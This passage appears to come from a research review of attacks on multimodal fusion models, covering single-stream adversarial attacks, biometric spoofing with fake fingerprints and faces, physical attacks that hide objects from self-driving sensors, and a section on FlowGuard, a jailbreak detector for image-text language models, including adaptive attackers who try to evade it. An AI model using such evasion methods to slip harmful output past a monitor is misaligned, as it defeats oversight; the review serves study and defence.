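A weaker attack, in which the attacker knew one stream's feature extractor but not how the model fused its streams or what the other two contained, gives clearer evidence. The defended model named more kitchen actions correctly than the oracle whether the attack was on pictures (24.5% versus 21.9%), motion (25.6% versus 23.8%) or sound (27.1% versus 25.6%). Ordinary fusion's accuracy still fell below 0.5% in all three cases, so an attacker doesn't need to understand the fusion step to defeat it.

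The measured scores also overstate worst-case robustness if the search missed a more damaging change. The true identification gap under the white-box attack could be larger than 5.1 points for the kitchen pictures, and the true drop below the clean score could also be larger than measured.

### Newer models have the same weakness

These experiments are old for machine learning and used small models, but recent systems fail in a similar way. *SoundBreak* (2026) tested models that combine sound, video and language, and altered only the sound. The most effective attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time, though attacks designed for one model often failed on others with a different architecture or sound encoder.

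One stream can cause a fused model to fail even without an attacker. *When One Modality Sabotages the Others* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "modality sabotage" for cases in which one stream leads to a confident mistake that overrides the other evidence, much as one large wrong logit can outweigh two correct ones in an average.

When only two streams conflict, even an ideal model may be unable to tell which is right. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave 13 multimodal language models passages as text, as pictures of text, or as both. When the text and the picture contradicted each other, which one a model followed depended on the model, the dataset and even the order of the inputs. A preference that changes with input order can't reflect a judgement about reliability. Additional training on examples helped moderately, but most of the other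 remedies tested did not.

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests five fusion models by disturbing one sensor at a time. The strongest vertical blur of the camera image lowered the average precision of both object detectors by about 25%, while removing 70% of the radar points lowered it by less than 3%. In one model that estimates distances, the same blur increased the average error fivefold, while a 200% error in the radar distances increased it by 13%.

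Camera data can evidently replace radar data much better than the reverse. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' dependence on dense camera features and their filtering of radar points. Without a radar-only oracle, though, we can't tell how much of the damage from blur comes from missing information and how much from poor fusion. Depending on one stream is especially risky if that stream is easy to attack, and Yang, Wei and colleagues point out that training can favour a vulnerable stream.

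The 25% figure may understate the dependence, because Zhou and colleagues blurred only the front camera and the dataset has six cameras around the car. Under almost every kind of strong blur, one detector's score fell from 0.47 and levelled off at about 0.35, which may be roughly what the other cameras and the radar can achieve when the front camera is useless. The experiments also used fixed kinds of distortion and didn't search for the most harmful change, so the small effect of the radar attacks doesn't establish worst-case robustness.

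### Streams made from the same source

The most direct way to study overlap is to use streams that share nearly everything. Yang, Lin and colleagues did this in a small experiment where they took two to five frames from the same video and attacked one of them. An early-fusion network was much less robust than one that processed each frame separately and averaged the results, perhaps because early fusion mixed the altered frame with the clean ones from the start.

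*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) used two images made from the same financial data, one showing prices and trading volumes and the other showing indicators. When only one image was attacked, late fusion was often more robust than early fusion because the other image's path to the output was still intact. But some models still failed quickly, and which image was more vulnerable depended on the network. Attacks on both images remained difficult for either type of fusion to withstand, even when the attacker could change each value by only 2 steps out of 255.

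Heavy overlap didn't guarantee robustness, as in Kim and Ghosh's linear model. Neither experiment varied the amount of overlap while holding the task, networks and attack fixed. A researcher could do this by starting with three identical streams and hiding a growing share of the evidence from two of them. Training a new oracle at each step would separate overlap's effect on the remaining information from its effect on the detector's ability to find the bad stream.

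### Training against attacks

Another defence is to train the whole model, rather than only its fusion layers, on attacked examples. In *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) first attacked each stream of a single model in turn. Attacks of equal relative strength did very different amounts of damage, and video was the most vulnerable stream on the MOSEI sentiment dataset. They then added a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is largest for streams where a small change in the features would raise the loss most.

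The main tests attacked all the streams at once by changing the features inside the model. The table gives the percentage of examples that the model got right both before and after the strongest standard attack. For each dataset, it shows the training method that gained most from the penalty.

| Dataset | Undefended | Ordinary training on attacks | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSEI (sentiment) | 0.0 | 55.8 | 68.5 |
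| UR-FUNNY (humour) | 5.2 | 41.2 | 59.6 |
| AV-MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 11.1 |

The attack corrupted every stream, so overlap between the streams could not provide intact evidence. Low overlap is therefore a doubtful explanation for the poor result on AV-MNIST, even though the earlier estimates found most of that dataset's information in the pictures alone. AV-MNIST also has ten possible answers, while the other two tasks have two.

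Attacking only the weakest stream during training was not a reliable substitute for attacking all streams. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attacked only the video, three of four training methods gave lower robustness to the joint attack on MOSEI than when they attacked every stream. With one method, robustness was 51.9% instead of 55.8%.

Defences also need testing by people who didn't design them. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested several earlier defences for audio-visual models against stronger attacks. Methods that trained on attacked examples beat the others by 10.9 points. A new training scheme beat the best earlier method, by Yang, Wei and colleagues, by an average of 2.3 points.

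Zhang, Liang and colleagues list the odd-one-out defence among their baselines, but don't name it among the defences they attacked. Their attack also altered both streams, which breaks the assumption the defence relies on. The evidence for how it performs under single-stream attack therefore still comes from its designers' own tests.

### Watching how the streams agree

In *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of checking consistency to jailbreak detection in language models that accept images. Jailbreaks are inputs that make a model produce harmful content it would normally refuse. The attacker may alter the text, the image or both.

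Their detector, FlowGuard, runs the model on the text alone, on the image with a neutral request to describe it, and on the two together. Each run gives a probability distribution over the first word or word fragment of the reply. Call these distributions P_text, P_image and P_both. FlowGuard calculates four numbers from them:

- U_v = D(P_both ‖ P_text), which is large when the image changes what the text alone would have produced
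- U_t = D(P_both ‖ P_image), the same for the influence of the text
- R = 1 − JSD(P_text, P_image), which is 1 when the two separate predictions are identical
- S = ½[H(P_text) + H(P_image)] − H(P_both), which is positive when the combined prediction is more certain than the separate ones are on average

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and JSD is a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1 bit.

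FlowGuard's quantities are named after those in Williams and Beer's decomposition but measure something different, as Yeon and colleagues acknowledge. R measures agreement between the two streams' predictions, and streams can agree because both are uninformative or because both are wrong. In the exclusive-or example, each stream alone gives a fifty-fifty prediction, so R is 1, although the true redundancy is 0.

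Yeon and colleagues fitted the detector to 10,000 ordinary pairs of images and questions, without showing it any attacks. It flags an input if its four numbers are unusual compared with those pairs. In one set of tests, attacks on the image alone succeeded 51–84% of the time without a defence and 6–7% of the time with FlowGuard. For attacks on the text alone, FlowGuard reduced the success rate from 52–58% to 9–14%. The detector also flagged 2.4% of harmless inputs.

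FlowGuard blocks the reply, whereas the odd-one-out defence recovers the right answer from the intact stream. Blocking suits a chatbot facing a harmful request better than it suits a car, and it doesn't require the detector to identify which stream is bad.

Agreement alone was a poor sign of safety. Yeon and colleagues warn that redundancy can be high both for harmless inputs and for cooperative attacks, which use text and image together. They measured how well each number separated attacks from harmless inputs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a benchmark where the harm comes from the combination of text and image, R scored about 0.32, worse than chance, while S scored above 0.88. The attacks apparently left the separate predictions in agreement but made the combined prediction unusually uncertain.

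Attacks on both streams don't always keep the streams in agreement. In the experiments by Zhang, Liang and colleagues, the attacks that worked best on unfamiliar models made the sound and video features less alike. A consistency check might catch those attacks, but an attacker who knows about the check has a reason to keep the streams consistent.

Yeon and colleagues tested two attackers of this kind. The first knew the detector and tried to keep all four numbers close to normal while producing harmful output. No setting achieved both, but the detector's overall score for separating attacks from harmless inputs fell from 0.94 to as low as 0.78 before the attack stopped working. The second attacker pushed the text and the image towards the same opening words. It succeeded 86.4% of the time without the detector and 11.2% with it. The streams agreed on the most likely opening but not on the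 rest of the distribution, and S was −0.31, compared with +0.42 on harmless inputs. An attacker who could match the whole distribution would remove that clue, and these tests don't rule out such an input.

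## Physical attacks on biometric systems and vehicles

Biometric systems recognise people by physical traits such as faces and fingerprints. A system that uses several traits scores how well each one matches its record for the claimed identity, then combines the scores and accepts the person if the result passes a threshold. An impostor who presents a copied fingerprint attacks one stream of this fusion system. Designers long considered systems with several traits more secure than systems with one. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, trace this view to the intuition that an impostor would have to fake every trait.

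### A perfect fake of one trait

*Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* (Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju, 2009) examined what happens when an impostor fakes only one trait, and proposed two fusion rules that resist this better than the traditional ones. *Uma Nova Abordagem Robusta de Fusão Biométrica* (Ling, Rodrigues and Lee, 2009) reported error rates for the same two rules.

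Their system combined a face matcher with a fingerprint matcher. They made no physical fakes. To simulate a perfect one, they gave the system a genuine image of the target's face together with the impostor's own fingerprint. They first set the threshold so that only 0.1% of impostors got in with their own face and fingerprint. With a perfect fake face, the share that got in depended on the fusion rule:

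- likelihood ratio, a standard rule: 42.99%
- fuzzy logic, which encodes a designer's judgements about each trait: 4.71%
- extended likelihood ratio, which allows for fakes: 4.33%

A weighted sum of the two scores, the other standard rule they tested, also let in far more impostors than before.

The likelihood ratio rule divides the probability of each score if the person is the owner by its probability if the person is an ordinary impostor, then multiplies the resulting ratios. Suppose an impostor's fake face gets a score that is 1,000 times as likely for the owner as for an ordinary impostor, while the score from the impostor's own fingerprint is only a twentieth as likely. The product is 50, so a system with a threshold of 20 accepts the impostor. This rule rejects the fewest owners for any given rate of accepted impostors when its probabilities are right, but its probabilities for impostors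 come from people who didn't fake any trait.

The extended rule adds fakes to its model of impostors. Ling and colleagues assumed that 1% of impostors try to fake the face, the fingerprint or both, with equal probability, and that a fake face works 70% of the time and a fake fingerprint 30%. About 0.4% of impostors would then have a convincing fake face and their own fingerprint. The table shows how this changes the ratio in some invented cases.

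| Person | Face | Fingerprint | Ordinary ratio | Extended ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1,400 |
| Impostor with a fake face | 1,000 | 1/20 | 50 | about 10 |
| Impostor with a fake fingerprint | 1/2 | 1,000 | 500 | about 190 |

In the second row, the extended ratio could not rise above about 12.5, however convincing the face was. The rule limits the influence of any single stream, much as averaging probabilities instead of raw scores does. With a threshold of 20, the rule would reject this impostor and still accept the owner. The third row matters in tests with actual spoofs.

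*Multimodal fusion vulnerability to non-zero effort (spoof) imposters* (Johnson, Tan and Schuckers, 2010) studied a system with face, iris and fingerprint matchers when an impostor fakes some of the traits but not all. *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks* (Akhtar, 2012) reviewed those results, which also relied on simulated perfect fakes, and reported that one fake could be enough to fool the system even with three traits. A majority vote among three traits can outvote one fake, but a rule that adds or multiplies scores can let one very high score outweigh two low ones. *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system* (Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju, 2010) pointed out that each extra trait also gives an attacker another target.

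### Real fakes are worse, but often good enough

Assuming that a fake is a perfect copy is pessimistic, especially for fingerprints. Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues therefore simulated fakes of varying quality in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, with scores between those of ordinary impostors and those of owners. For example, if impostors averaged 10 points and owners 110, a fake 15% of the way from impostor to owner would average 25.

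In one system set to accept 1% of ordinary impostors, fake fingerprints just above the 15% mark let more than half of impostors through. Fake faces of the same quality let fewer through. The fingerprint matcher was better than the face matcher at telling owners from impostors, so it still caught many impostors who used a fake face, while the face matcher caught fewer of those who used a fake fingerprint.

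Akhtar then tested physical fakes, including latex and silicone copies of fingerprints and photographs of faces shown to the camera. The table gives results for latex fingerprints and for face photographs similar to the system's own. All figures are percentages, measured with the system set to accept 1% of impostors who use no fakes.

| Fusion rule | Owners rejected | Fake face accepted | Latex fingerprint accepted | Both fakes accepted | Simulated perfect fingerprint accepted |
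|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 17.4 | 15.6 | 28.4 | 46.0 | 69.0 |
| Product | 5.2 | 1.9 | 63.2 | 66.6 | 94.4 |
| Weighted sum | 5.1 | 2.2 | 64.9 | 67.8 | 95.1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 5.5 | 1.2 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 95.2 |
| Extended likelihood ratio | 5.6 | 1.2 | 64.7 | 66.0 | 94.9 |

Under the last four rules, an impostor with a latex fingerprint gained at most 3.4 points by faking the face too, so the face matcher gave almost no protection against someone with a good copy of the finger. The plain sum accepted fewer latex fingerprints because it relied less on the fingerprint, but it also accepted many more fake faces and rejected more than three times as many owners.

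The quality of the copy made a large difference. In a second experiment, the last four rules accepted 19% to 21% of silicone fingerprints, but would have accepted about 96% of simulated perfect copies. Biggio and colleagues found that the low scores of fake fingerprints mostly resemble those of ordinary impostors, while the high scores mostly resemble those of owners, meaning that many copies are poor and some are very good. *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) also confirmed that faking one trait can work, but found the perfect-copy assumption too pessimistic in some cases. All these tests with physical fakes come from one research group at the University of Cagliari, so they don't independently confirm one another.

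Some conditions in Akhtar's experiments favoured the attacker. The people whose fingers were copied cooperated in making the copies, and the system used only match scores and did not check for signs of life. The test subjects were composites, each pairing one person's face with another person's finger.

The extended likelihood ratio, designed to resist fakes, accepted almost as many latex fingerprints as the ordinary version. Akhtar blames its assumption that every successful fake is perfect, but the extended version hardly helped even when the simulated fakes were perfect (last column of the table). A more likely explanation is that Akhtar kept the original settings, which treat fingerprints as hard to fake and so discount the wrong stream. In the invented example, the impostor with a fake fingerprint still gets a ratio of about 190. If the rule's probabilities are accurate, no more than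 about 1% of ordinary impostors can get a ratio above 100, so a threshold set to accept 1% of them can't be much higher than 100. The rule would therefore accept this impostor.

### An owner and an impostor with the same scores

Better settings would help only partly, because an excellent fingerprint score and a poor face score can come from either an impostor using a copy of the owner's fingerprint or the owner standing in bad light. If both people get the same scores, no rule that uses only the scores can accept the owner and reject the impostor.

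If the system requires both traits to match, an impostor must fake both. But if each matcher wrongly rejects 5% of legitimate users, and their errors are independent, the system wrongly rejects 9.75% of them. That rate might be more acceptable for a door lock than for a busy border crossing.

With more than two scores, a system can discard an outlier. In *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks*, Wild, Radu and colleagues (2016) propose taking the median and averaging only the scores close to it. Suppose an impostor's own face and two of their own fingers score 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and a fake finger scores 0.95. The ordinary average is 0.35, which would pass a threshold of 0.3. The median is 0.175. If the system keeps only scores within 0.2 of the median, it discards the fake finger's score, and the average of the rest is 0.15, which is below the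 threshold.

A very wide limit turns this method into the ordinary average, and a very narrow one turns it into the median, so the designer can trade accuracy on honest users against resistance to fakes. Wild and colleagues also add a liveness score for each sample, which estimates how likely it is to come from a living person. All the scores have to be on a comparable scale, and most of them have to be intact, so the method would not help against someone who had copied most of the fingers that the system checks.

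### Hiding objects through the camera

Biometric attackers usually want the system to accept something false, while most of the vehicle attacks here are meant to make the car miss something real.

In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked models that detect objects by fusing camera images with LiDAR points. They altered only the images, using adversarial patches, which are patterns optimised to make a network fail. The camera is the less informative sensor for this task, since LiDAR-only models locate objects much better than camera-only models. But a patch is cheap to print, while attacks on LiDAR have needed laser equipment or industrial 3D printers.

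One study tested six fusion models and one camera-only model on nuScenes, a dataset recorded by cars with cameras on all sides and a LiDAR on the roof. It first mapped how strongly each part of the image could affect the detections. In most of the models, only the areas showing objects had much effect. In two, the background mattered too, so a patch on the road could hide objects near it. A conventional road patch made the fusion model BEVFusion-PKU miss objects close to the patch but did not disturb DeepInteraction, another fusion model.

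A patch on the target object lowered the models' average confidence in detecting it from 0.728 to 0.156. Patches on the background lowered the mean average precision of the two more sensitive models from 0.824 to 0.353. Mean average precision covers all the objects in a scene, so the background patches affected far more than one target.

The LiDAR data were intact throughout and contained most of the evidence about where the objects were. The damage therefore seems to come from poor fusion, as in the benchmark attacks, where one altered stream overrode two good ones. A car that also ran a separate LiDAR detector and braked for anything it reported could have used that evidence, but it would also have braked for the detector's false alarms.

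The attacker in these tests had detailed knowledge of the model and could compute the patch from its gradients. Cheng and colleagues add that tests in simulation and in the physical world support the attack's practicality. They distinguish their work from a 2021 study by Park and colleagues, which also attacked fusion through the camera but mainly altered images digitally and targeted one early model with a single camera view.

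An attacker can also do harm without knowing the model. Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar models with disturbances that required no such knowledge, and the models lost much more performance from blurred images than from altered radar points. Each of the eight camera disturbances imitated a physical cause. Three kinds of blur imitated something like dust on the lens, and another distortion imitated an extra lens placed in front of the camera. The other four were kinds of motion blur, based on earlier work showing that sound can interfere with a camera's image stabiliser. Zhou and colleagues applied all eight to recorded images, so the results do not show how easily someone could produce these distortions at a moving car.

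### A false distance in the right direction

Fusion does stop some attacks. Early LiDAR spoofing, in which an attacker shines laser pulses at the sensor to create false points, worked against detectors that used LiDAR alone but failed against camera-LiDAR fusion. If the false points formed a car on an empty road, the camera image contradicted them.

In 2022, Hallyburton and colleagues defeated fusion with an attack that took the scene into account. It altered only the LiDAR data and, as Cheng and colleagues note, required no access to the model's internals. Others call it the frustum attack. A frustum is the widening wedge of space that appears within one patch of a camera image.

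Such an attack can get past a consistency check because a camera measures direction well but distance poorly. If there is a real car 30 metres ahead, false LiDAR points 15 metres ahead in the same direction fall within the part of the image that shows the car, so the two sensors appear to agree. Both provide evidence of the car's presence and direction, which the attacker does not change. The attacker falsifies only the distance, for which the system relies mainly on the LiDAR.

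In this case, overlap made the attack harder but did not prevent it. The attacker had to find out what the camera could see and keep the false points consistent with it. A second sensor that measured distance well, such as radar, would extend the overlap to distance, which the attack changes.

### One object, every sensor

An attacker has to fake a face and a fingerprint separately, but can target several of a car's sensors with one object because they all observe the same road. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked both of the main sensors this way in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*.

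They started from the assumption behind fusion as a defence, that if an attacker can't reach every sensor, some fusion algorithm could always use an intact one to detect or prevent the attack. This is correct for hidden obstacles, because the car can brake whenever either sensor detects something. But that rule isn't a general defence, because it would let an attacker create a false obstacle by corrupting one sensor. It also fails if both sensors miss the object.

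The difficulty was to find one physical change that affected both. The options they considered differ in what they reach:

| Change | Camera | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers or paint on an object | changes its colour and texture | barely any effect |
| Laser pulses aimed at the LiDAR | not shown to fool detectors | adds false points |
| A different shape | changes the pixels | moves the points |

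Separate attacks on the two sensors would have needed precise timing and more equipment, so the researchers attacked both through an object's shape. They altered a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, until the fusion system no longer detected it, while keeping its appearance close to normal. The altered cone looked slightly worn or broken.

Cao and colleagues attacked the fusion algorithms in two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, with full knowledge of how the algorithms worked. They tested three types of object, each in 100 driving scenes from the KITTI dataset.

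| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Objects added digitally to recorded scenes | success in over 91% |
| Different positions and angles of approach | over 95% on average |
| A fusion algorithm other than the one the object was designed for | about 75% on average |
| Printed object, real LiDAR on a vehicle | missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Printed object, camera and LiDAR, miniature scene | both missed it at 85–90% of 20 positions |
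| Apollo in a driving simulator, 100 runs | collision in 100%, against 0% with a normal cone |

The normal cone was a control, and it shows that the altered shape caused the crashes, not a general weakness with cones. If the runs were independent, 100 collisions in 100 runs mean that the true collision rate in that simulated setting is very likely above 97%. The real-world tests are less complete. The test with a LiDAR on a real vehicle measured only LiDAR detection, the test with both sensors used a miniature scene, and the crashes happened in simulation.

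### Why the overlap itself becomes the target

Let O stand for the object's shape and surface. The camera's reading and the LiDAR's reading both depend on it:

X1 = camera(O) + noise, and X2 = LiDAR(O) + noise.

The readings X1 and X2 overlap largely because both contain information about the same object, O. An attack on the camera changes X1 but not X2, so X2 still provides evidence against the altered reading. In a common-cause attack, the attacker replaces O with a different object, O′, which changes both readings together.

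Counting corrupted streams is then no longer useful. A rule that can outvote one bad sensor out of three relies on the other two being unaffected, but here a single change affects every sensor that depends on the altered property. Consistency checks detect little, since both sensors are working correctly and accurately measuring the same strange cone. More overlap of this kind lets an attacker affect more sensors with one change.

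The altered cone also undermines the usual argument that two detectors will rarely fail together. If each misses one ordinary cone in 100, and their misses are independent, both miss only one in 10,000. The altered cone makes the misses occur together. In the miniature test, both sensors missed it at 17 or 18 of 20 positions.

But the object is still in the lane, where it reflects light and returns laser points. In a user study, Cao and colleagues found that the objects did not stand out from a driver's view. The attack leaves the evidence of an obstacle in place but changes how the networks interpret it. The information ceiling may therefore have hardly changed, and a better detector could in principle find the object in the same data.

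Some of that evidence may never reach the detector, though. A LiDAR can produce millions of points per second, so many systems divide space into cells and keep only summaries for each cell, such as average height and brightness. Some reduce these further to a flat map seen from above. This saves computing time, but two objects with different shapes can have the same summaries, and a network that receives only the summaries cannot distinguish them. The information left after this step therefore limits how well the network can perform.

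### A pedestrian built from text prompts

Newer methods need less access to the target. *Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to revise written descriptions of a pedestrian, from which other models generate a three-dimensional figure. One description mainly controls the figure's shape and another its appearance. The method has access only to the final detections and their confidence scores, and it revises the descriptions to lower those scores.

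The figure is designed to be missed by two detectors, one that uses camera images and one that fuses camera images with LiDAR. The researchers render each figure into nuScenes scenes, simulate its laser returns, and view it from four angles, so testing one figure on both detectors takes eight queries. They also keep its size and point cloud close to those of real pedestrians. They report high success rates against both detectors.

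Both detectors use the camera, so they are less independent than they seem. Cheng and colleagues showed that changing only the image can make a fusion model miss an object, even when the LiDAR data are intact. When Agent-OBJ meets its stated success criterion, the figure's appearance may therefore be the main reason. Showing that the figure also misleads LiDAR would require testing it on a detector that uses only LiDAR. Cao and colleagues' test of LiDAR detection with a printed object is more direct evidence on whether a physical object can mislead LiDAR.

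Li and colleagues say that an object optimised against one type of detector tends to overfit to it and transfer poorly to the other. This suggests that a second type of detector makes the attacker's search harder, because a single design has to fool both, but it is unclear how much harder.

### Would a third kind of sensor help?

Cao and colleagues designed their object against camera and LiDAR, but many cars also have radar or ultrasonic sensors that can trigger an emergency brake. They argue that a crash could still happen, citing a study in which the emergency brakes of popular car models failed to prevent crashes 60% of the time. They add that even if the car stops, a vehicle behind may hit it.

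Neither reason shows that radar would miss the cone. The 60% figure describes emergency brakes in general, and if it applied here, the brake would still prevent 40% of the crashes. The second reason concerns the consequences of stopping suddenly, which any car faces when it brakes for a real obstacle. Together, the reasons show that a separate brake is an imperfect safeguard, but they don't establish whether a detector that fused all three sensors would have found the object.

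Adding radar doesn't rule out a common-cause attack either, since the foil-wrapped objects in the review by Khan and colleagues can deceive radar too. But an attacker must then consider how an object reflects radio waves as well as its shape and colour, and fooling only the other two sensors may no longer be enough. That depends on the fusion rule. If the car brakes only when at least two of the three sensors detect an obstacle, a detection by radar alone won't make it brake.

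An extra sensor helps against this kind of attack only if it responds to something that the physical change leaves intact. A second LiDAR of the same model, mounted beside the first, protects well against a broken LiDAR but probably very little against a misleading object, because it would mostly detect the same altered shape. Microphones that pick up an engine around a corner rely on a different physical property from the cameras, but they can't detect a silent cone.

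### From recorded data to traffic

None of these vehicle studies measured how often an attack would succeed against a commercial fleet on public roads. Researchers mostly test models whose code they can obtain. Zhou and colleagues, for example, left early fusion out of their comparison because they could not get working open-source code for it. Apollo and Autoware are full driving systems, so tests on them are more realistic than tests on an isolated detector, but a company's deployed version may have different sensors, networks and safety rules.

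The review by Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that researchers have tested few published attacks against systems that use fusion. Li and colleagues say that many existing attacks on fusion are limited because they require unrealistic access to the model or focus on a single sensor. Their own attacker needs many outputs from the target system, including confidence scores, which a passenger or bystander would not normally see. Cao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could buy or rent a car and reverse-engineer its software, as others have done with Tesla's Autopilot.

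Another limitation of tests on recorded scenes is that the recording continues in the same way whether or not the detector fails. A real car gets closer to the object, senses it from new angles and combines detections over time, so missing the object in one frame may be harmless if the car detects it in the next. A driving simulator lets the detector's output affect what happens next, but its images and laser returns are only as realistic as its model of the sensors.

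Biometrics is a rare case where simulated and real attacks have been compared on the same systems. With likelihood-ratio fusion, the simulation predicted that about 95% of perfect fingerprint copies would pass, and 65% of the latex copies did. For silicone, the predicted rate was 97% and the actual rate was 21%. The simulation therefore overstated the success rate by a factor of about 1.5 for latex and 4.5 for silicone, but even the silicone copies passed about 20 times as often as an impostor's own finger. Simulated attacks on cars may overstate success by a different factor, or understate it if an attacker can keep improving the object. Measuring the error would require tests of full-size objects on a closed track, with the car's own sensors and software running and an ordinary object as a control.
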